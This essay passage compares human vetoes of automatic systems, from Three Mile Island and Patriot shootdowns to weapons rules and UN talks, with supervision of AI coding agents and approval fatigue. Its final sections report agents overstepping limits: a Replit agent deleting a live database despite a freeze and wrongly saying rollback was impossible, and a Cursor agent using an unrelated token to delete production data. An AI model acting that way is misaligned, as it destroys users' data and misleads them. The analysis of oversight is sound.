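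As coolant escaped, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, and concluded that the reactor had too much water. They had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so within about two and a half minutes of the pumps starting, they had shut one down and cut the flow from the other to a trickle.

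More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission, led by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the emergency cooling had stayed on through the early stages.

The automatic system acted correctly, but people with the authority to overrule it did so within minutes. On the time-reliability curve, a crew has a 1 in 10,000 chance of still lacking a diagnosis after an hour. One accident cannot disprove that figure, but this one shows how much the curve depends on instruments that point to the right diagnosis.

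The NRC responded in April 1979 with a rule for reactors from the same manufacturer. If low pressure started the emergency pumps, operators had to leave them on for at least 20 minutes and until the coolant was at least 50°F below its boiling point, unless the low-pressure pumps had taken over. Plants also adopted symptom-based procedures, which let operators respond to measurements such as temperature and pressure without first identifying the fault.

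ONR also says that during the 30 minutes, operators should not be able to disable or weaken a working safety system while the plant's protection signal for it is still active. They can start the system early or step in if it fails. An F-16 pilot, by contrast, can cancel an automatic recovery.

Taking away the operators' veto can do harm when emergency cooling starts by mistake in a reactor that has no leak. According to the industry paper that the NRC reviewed, the pressuriser may then fill up and push water through the safety valves. If one of them sticks open, the reactor has a real leak. Operators have to recognise the mistake and stop the pumps, possibly in less than 10 minutes.

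In that situation, the Three Mile Island crew's reaction would have been correct. The pressuriser level rises in both cases, but at Three Mile Island the reactor's pressure was falling, which pointed to a leak. A rule that only made operators wait 20 minutes would prevent both the harmful override and the necessary one. The 1979 rule avoided this because it applied only when low pressure had started the pumps, and it based the decision to stop them on a temperature that operators could read.

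## Rules for weapons that fire under human supervision

The US military's rules for weapons that can fire by themselves set no minimum time for operators to act, whereas nuclear regulators expect a plant's owner to show that operators have enough time. The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department first issued the directive in 2012, nine years after Patriot missiles shot down two friendly jets, and revised it in January 2023.

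### Directive 3000.09

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further input once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon malfunctions.

| Category | Who selects the target | Default action | Special senior review |
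|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | No launch | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, but an operator can stop it | The weapon fires | Yes, except for certain defences |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | The weapon fires | Yes, if it uses lethal or physical force |

A human veto does not make a weapon less autonomous under US policy. Patriot's automatic mode and Aegis's Auto-Special setting both fit the operator-supervised category of autonomous weapons.

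The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. People can exercise this judgement during planning as well as during use, so a commander who decides where and when to switch a weapon on may satisfy the rule without seeing the target.

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Operator-supervised weapons can skip this review if they target equipment rather than people and defend staffed bases or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends more missiles than the defenders can handle one by one.

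Exempt weapons still need realistic testing, trained operators and a legal review. Their displays must show which actions the operator has to take and which the machine will take. That requirement addresses the confusion of April 2003, when an order to ready the Patriot launchers caused a launch. But senior officials do not have to check that the design and planned use of exempt weapons account for risks to anything that is not a target.

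The Department of Defense's 2012 exemption covered only crewed platforms and installations. In 2023 the department extended it to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which Breaking Defense noted would make armed robots easier to develop. The new clause does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks. This omission is hard to justify, because lack of time is the main reason to let a machine fire without waiting for human approval, and a commander can accept losing an uncrewed boat more easily than shooting down a crewed aircraft by mistake.

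### Three assumptions and the Patriot cases

A weapon aimed only at equipment can still kill the crew inside, although the exemption is based on the assumption that such weapons pose less risk to people. The rule stops a machine from targeting individual soldiers, but it does not stop it from firing at a crewed aircraft, which counts as equipment even when correctly identified. The machine can also misidentify its target, as when Patriot's computer classified the British Tornado, with two people aboard, as a missile.

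The exemption also assumes a defended place, which should keep automatic fire close to something worth protecting. The Patriot units involved in the F/A-18 shootdown had people to protect, so the exemption could still have applied, but the units were spread out along a road, which may have caused the false missile track. The 2023 wording weakens the assumption further by allowing the weapon to be located away from the base it defends.

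The third assumption is that a person can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. In the F/A-18 case, the only chance to do so after the launch was during the missiles' short flight. Supervision of this kind can rarely stop a battery's first mistake, which can destroy an aircraft with a single missile, though it can stop the battery from repeating the mistake.

The exemption has some justification. A review in Washington would not give a crew any more time, and a defence that waits for approval may fail against a large attack. The directive could still require developers to measure how long operators need to recognise a false target and compare that with the time they will have, as nuclear plants do.

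### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision, particularly one that shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. Gallego's office lists friendly fire among the subjects of the letter's six questions. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Human authority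 alone would not prevent mistaken attacks, since the captain of the Vincennes had full authority over the missiles that hit Flight 655.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* raises the narrower problem of weapons that can already operate fully autonomously but that the military fields as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. A commander under pressure may be able to change such a policy much faster than an engineer could change the weapon.

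### Intercepting a missile soon after launch

In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a missile shield, later named Golden Dome, with interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. This phase lasts roughly three minutes for a solid-fuel intercontinental missile and somewhat longer for a liquid-fuel one. The missile is easy to see then because of its hot exhaust, and it has not yet released its warheads or decoys.

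The following budget uses round, partly invented numbers to show how little of that time a person might get.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Detect the launch and work out the missile's path | 50 |
| Interceptor flies to the missile | 110 |
| Left for a human decision | 20 |
| Total burn time | 180 |

The imaginary operator in the simple model of the veto, who typically needs 20 seconds to decide, would finish in time for only half of the missiles. If each shot needed approval, the other half would get past this layer of the defence. If each shot went ahead unless vetoed, the system would fire at that half before the operator had finished deciding.

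More interceptors could give the operator more time to decide. If one were always close enough to arrive in 90 seconds instead of 110, the operator would have 40 seconds and would finish in time in 88% of cases. But each interceptor would then cover a smaller area. If that area grows with the square of the flight time, the shield would need about 50% more interceptors (110² ÷ 90² ≈ 1.5). A government that says it wants a human decision can choose to pay for the extra interceptors.

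The operator would also need information to tell an attack from a satellite launch or a missile test. A rocket carrying a satellite burns its engines for several minutes as it climbs, as a missile does, and a test missile looks much like an armed one. An operator who knows about an announced launch has information that an infrared sensor lacks, but planners could give the machine the same information hours earlier.

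Golden Dome would also be a doubtful fit for the directive's exemption. A boosting missile is a time-critical target, but a shield over a whole country may not count as "local defense" of an installation. If it doesn't, an automatic mode would need senior approval.

### The talks in Geneva

For more than a decade, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 member states work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

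A group of government experts (the GGE) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements" of a possible agreement. Its December draft on "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), the *Rolling text* (2025), included limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements. By the following summer the draft no longer restricted these weapons to "military objectives by nature". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the laws of war, objected to this change in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

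Military objectives by nature are objects that are military however they are used, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may no longer be one when the weapon strikes. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that can be triggered by the presence of people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers.

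The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the result "monumental", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting held the following week. The agreed elements apply existing law to these weapons and require human judgement and control. They also require users to be able to understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and fundamental changes, and asked for negotiations on a binding protocol.

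Russia saw no convincing case for new prohibitions. It agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to choose what form it takes. Türkiye said, according to a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, that it reads the text as neither requiring constant, direct control nor ruling out autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised beforehand.

The full conference met in November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign group, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the draft. But governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*,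 reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States.

### Does a power to intervene count as control?

The best argument for fixed limits is that the supervisor has too little time to check a target. Someone with ten seconds cannot find out whether a bus still carries soldiers or whether a man is trying to surrender, so a veto gives them no real control over the strike. The rules should therefore bar the weapon from attacking targets whose status needs checking. They can still allow automatic missile defence, because an incoming missile remains a military target throughout its flight.

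States that prefer a general standard can reply that a fixed list would sometimes forbid the right response. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a speedboat packed with explosives, but under the ICRC's rule no autonomous weapon could engage it, because a speedboat is not military by nature. These states can also point out that involving a person in every shot guarantees very little, since people approved the shots at Flight 655 and at the Super Hornets near the Gettysburg.

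Speedboat attacks are a difficulty, but an exception for small boats would also put fishermen at risk, and many of them work in the waters where navies fear these attacks. A crew that must deliberately choose to fire on an ambiguous target will sometimes fire too late. That may be acceptable where civilian traffic is heavy.

Target limits are only as reliable as the machine that applies them. A Patriot restricted to missiles would still have fired at the Tornado, which it had misclassified as a missile. The ICRC's proposed limit to objects that are military by nature would not have helped even if the computer had recognised the aircraft, since a fighter-bomber is such an object. The proposal protects civilians when the weapon identifies objects correctly, but it offers much less protection against misidentification or friendly fire.

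The experts' text gives little support to the idea that a veto alone is enough. On the last day the chair explained that the group's working description depends on what a weapon "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a Patriot battery would probably count as autonomous even in semi-automatic mode. The US directive instead classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous according to how it is "intended" to work.

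The two camps' positions are closer than their speeches suggest. Türkiye, with its pre-authorised limits, and the ICRC, with its permitted targets, both place the main human decision before the weapon starts operating. They disagree about who should set the limits and whether a treaty should make some of them compulsory.

### Deciding beforehand

People can decide in advance where a weapon may fire, for how long, at what, and how many times. The doctrine statements on Aegis already work partly this way. Directive 3000.09 requires engagements to stay within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get further input from an operator. Such a weapon uses management by exception inside the limits and management by consent outside them.

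The main advantage is that people can make the decision when they have time. Planners can look up airline routes and return corridors, ask other units about friendly flights, and argue about the answer, which an operator with a ten-second deadline has no time to do.

Limits also reduce the opportunities for mistakes. Suppose commanders in the earlier Patriot example allowed automatic fire for only two hours a day, when they expected an attack. If friendly flights were spread evenly through the day, the expected number of mistakes in automatic mode would fall from 2 to about 0.17, and the chance of at least one would fall from 86% to 15%. In the other 22 hours, a crew would have to approve each shot and could still make mistakes or respond too late.

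A cap on the number of shots limits the damage if other safeguards fail. A battery that must stop after two engagements cannot keep firing at friendly aircraft until it runs out of missiles. But the same cap would prevent it from engaging most of the missiles in a real attack if 12 arrived together, so commanders have to set the cap according to the size of the attack they expect.

The serious weakness is that conditions change after people set the limits. On the night of the Gettysburg incident, commanders switched strike jets to air defence, and the cruiser no longer had an accurate picture of which aircraft were still flying. A rule written that afternoon might have been wrong by midnight. Limits can also be poor from the start, as with Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which were too broad.

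An expiry time reduces the risk that a weapon operates under outdated limits. If an important change happens at random about once a day, limits that last 12 hours have a 39% chance of being out of date before they expire, compared with 8% for limits that last two hours. But someone has to renew two-hour limits 12 times a day, and may soon do it without checking them.

The directive also requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests. This may catch a new type of threat over several months, but it is too slow for an air plan that changes overnight. Somebody on duty has to know which facts the limits depend on, hear when one of them changes, and be able to suspend automatic fire at once. That person can still veto the whole operating mode. To do so, they need to know that the plan has changed, which is much easier than working out in ten seconds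 whether a dot on the screen is a missile.

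## AI coding agents that act unless the user interrupts

An AI coding agent is a language model that can use a programmer's tools. The user types a request, and the agent reads files, runs commands and edits code, checking each result, until it finishes or stops to ask a question. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions, in which 229,000 requests led to about two million actions, or roughly nine per request. More than 45% of the actions were shell commands, which can run tests but can also delete files or change other systems.

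Users supervise these agents mainly by approving each action before it happens (management by consent) or by letting the agent run and interrupting it when something looks wrong (management by exception). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask before every file edit and command by default. Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

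Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user chose another default. An automated check blocks actions it rates as dangerous, and the rest go ahead without asking the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking.

Unlike a missile crew, a programmer seldom faces an outside deadline. Most edits could wait an hour without harm, so the veto window could stay open as long as the user liked. The window is short because the agent works fast and the user wants to do something else. A developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary.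 A user watching one of four equally busy sessions misses three-quarters of the actions as they happen.

### How users approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the largest body of field data, covering Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. A "turn" starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. Its comparison of users by experience includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

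| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. This is plausible, but the higher interruption rate does not show that they watch more closely. Suppose people interrupt only when actions go ahead automatically. New users would then interrupt a quarter of their automatic turns (5% ÷ 20%). If experienced users did the same, they would interrupt 10% of all turns, slightly more than they do. This comparison is rough because one figure counts sessions and the other counts turns. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusually trusting from the start.

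Users most often interrupted the agent to supply technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%), so many interruptions were not vetoes of dangerous actions. Claude classified these reasons, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations to check its work. Anthropic also could not see other companies' agents or any safeguards outside the recorded context. An interruption rate also excludes harmful actions that nobody interrupted.

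Baumann and colleagues found a similar rate among open-source developers who had agreed to publish their session logs. The developers interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected after another 45.7%, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that its code had failed. Objecting afterwards works well for a badly written function, which the agent can rewrite, but not for a deleted database. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code, so the agreement between the two studies is weak evidence about other agents.

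Company data suggest that people are mostly absent from long runs. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, classed supervision as low when a person was active for no more than 30% of a turn. The share of turns with low supervision rose from 9% in the shortest group to 83% in the longest 0.1%. Part of this increase follows from the definition of a turn, which ends when a person gives input, so a turn runs long only if the person gives none. The data also could not distinguish a user interrupting the agent from a user adding information.

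Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Developers most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%). Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rare, or developers may miss them.

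### Two readings of a 97% approval rate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This could be because most requests are harmless and users rightly accept them, or because users have stopped reading them.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully users review requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and two users each reject 30, giving both an approval rate of 97%. A careful user might reject nine of the dangerous requests and 21 others that were merely unwanted. An inattentive user who rejected requests at random would stop, on average, 0.3 of the dangerous ones.

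Anthropic's best evidence for inattention is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

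The drop fits the idea that repeated requests make people less attentive, although each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Fatigue cannot explain why more than 80% of testers approved a dangerous command early on. They were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have cared less than developers would on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support its change of default. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work, but it is strong evidence that people can click "approve" without judging the command.

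Developers' own accounts suggest that quick approval is sometimes careless and sometimes reasonable. Of the 107 who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. Quickly approving a request to read a file can be a sensible use of limited attention.

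In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review, and 21% did so for requests to read passwords or other sensitive files. Even among people who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among the others. Knowing about the risk evidently isn't enough to make people review requests closely. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more requests, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

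Users can be demanding when they have something substantial to judge. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, 13 times the rate for single actions. Many of these rejections probably concern taste or design rather than danger. Still, a plan is a better place for a human decision than a command late in a long series, because it comes once, describes the whole task, and Claude Code waits for the user's answer.

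Independent reviewers could separate the two readings by grading a random sample of real requests as dangerous or harmless, without knowing what the user had decided. If users approved both kinds equally often, they would not be distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. Developers could also record how long each request stayed on the screen, since nobody can read a long command in half a second. The best test would repeat the planted-command experiment in people's own projects, with their prior consent, and randomly vary how many requests came before the planted command.

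### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware. Lemkin had declared a freeze, and his written instructions were to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

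Lemkin had no chance to interrupt the agent. In Fast Company's account, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he ordered the freeze, then came back to the project and found the records gone. He thought he had set up management by consent, but the freeze was only an instruction. The agent could still change the live database, and no separate control made it wait.

Lemkin then asked about recovery, and the agent replied that a rollback would not work. He seems to have believed it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Lemkin showed automation bias by relying on the agent that had caused the damage to tell him whether he could repair it.

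The records turned out to be recoverable. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Lemkin recovered them manually, while Fast Company credited Replit with the recovery. Lemkin told Nolan that he now knew to challenge a claim that data could not be recovered.

Replit responded by automatically separating the databases used for development from those used by live apps. It also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's *Data recovery* now lets customers return a live database to an earlier point in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan. A user who is away when the agent makes a mistake can still undo it a week later.

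### Nine seconds or 48 hours

A deletion in April 2026 shows how much difference an undo period can make. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a staging environment, a copy for testing, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

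Crane, the founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The deletion took nine seconds. The operator in the simple model of the veto would stop an action that fast about 9% of the time, and if the action is a single command, there may be nothing left to interrupt once the agent has sent it. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, far too late to stop the deletion.

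Railway gave a person who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their mind, but when a program sent the same command, as the agent did, Railway deleted the volume immediately (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). If the 48-hour delay had also applied to programs, Crane's ten minutes would have been more than enough.

Railway eventually recovered the data, but the interruption still caused harm. Until the recovery, PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, and its customers could not see the bookings of people who arrived to collect cars. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), deletions sent by programs now also wait 48 hours.

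### Replacing the veto with an undo

Software designers can often let a user undo an action after it happens, which is impossible with a missile. The user then doesn't have to judge the action within seconds. Several designs allow this, but none covers every case.

| Design | What it gives the user | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | A way to restore earlier saved versions of files | Unsaved work, databases and other systems |
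| Isolated workspace | A copy to inspect and throw away | Outside systems that the agent can still reach |
| Delayed deletion | Hours or days to cancel | Losses that nobody notices in time |
| Approval for irreversible steps | A few decisions that deserve attention | Steps wrongly treated as reversible |

Version control is the most familiar way to undo an agent's edits. Programs such as Git keep earlier versions of a project and show which lines have changed. Anthropic relies on this in auto mode, where edits inside the project skip the automated check because users can review them later. An agent can therefore make many bad edits without doing lasting damage if the user saved a good version first and reviews the changes before using them.

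An isolated workspace protects more, but only if the agent's credentials don't work outside it. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the agent got out of it with a token that had access to everything in the account. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. A token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion, whether or not anyone was watching.

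Delayed deletion helps only if somebody notices the deletion before the delay ends. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 6 p.m. on Friday and the owner finds out at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and a 48-hour delay has expired. A longer delay uses more storage and can conflict with a customer's wish to erase personal data at once. Railway's 48-hour delay works better with an immediate alert.

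Approval remains useful for steps that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If that share held for a coding agent, a user who had to approve only irreversible actions would review about eight in every 1,000 and could reasonably spend a minute on each. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of individual actions, and many small edits may have lowered the share.

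Those eight are difficult to recognise. The command at PocketOS identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and did not mention a live database. A permission request should therefore show what the action will affect, as Wu and colleagues recommend. The hosting service should also enforce the approval itself. Crane suggests making a person type the volume's name or confirm by text message, so that the agent cannot complete the step alone.

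Developers ask for reversibility less often than its benefits warrant. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, 66% of the answers mentioned reliability and only 19% mentioned ways to limit or undo mistakes. More reliable agents would make fewer mistakes, but users would also have less reason to watch for them. An undo option still works for users who have stopped watching, as long as they discover the damage before the option expires. It can't make a published password or customer list secret again, because someone may already have copied it, so actions like these have to require approval or be unavailable to the agent.
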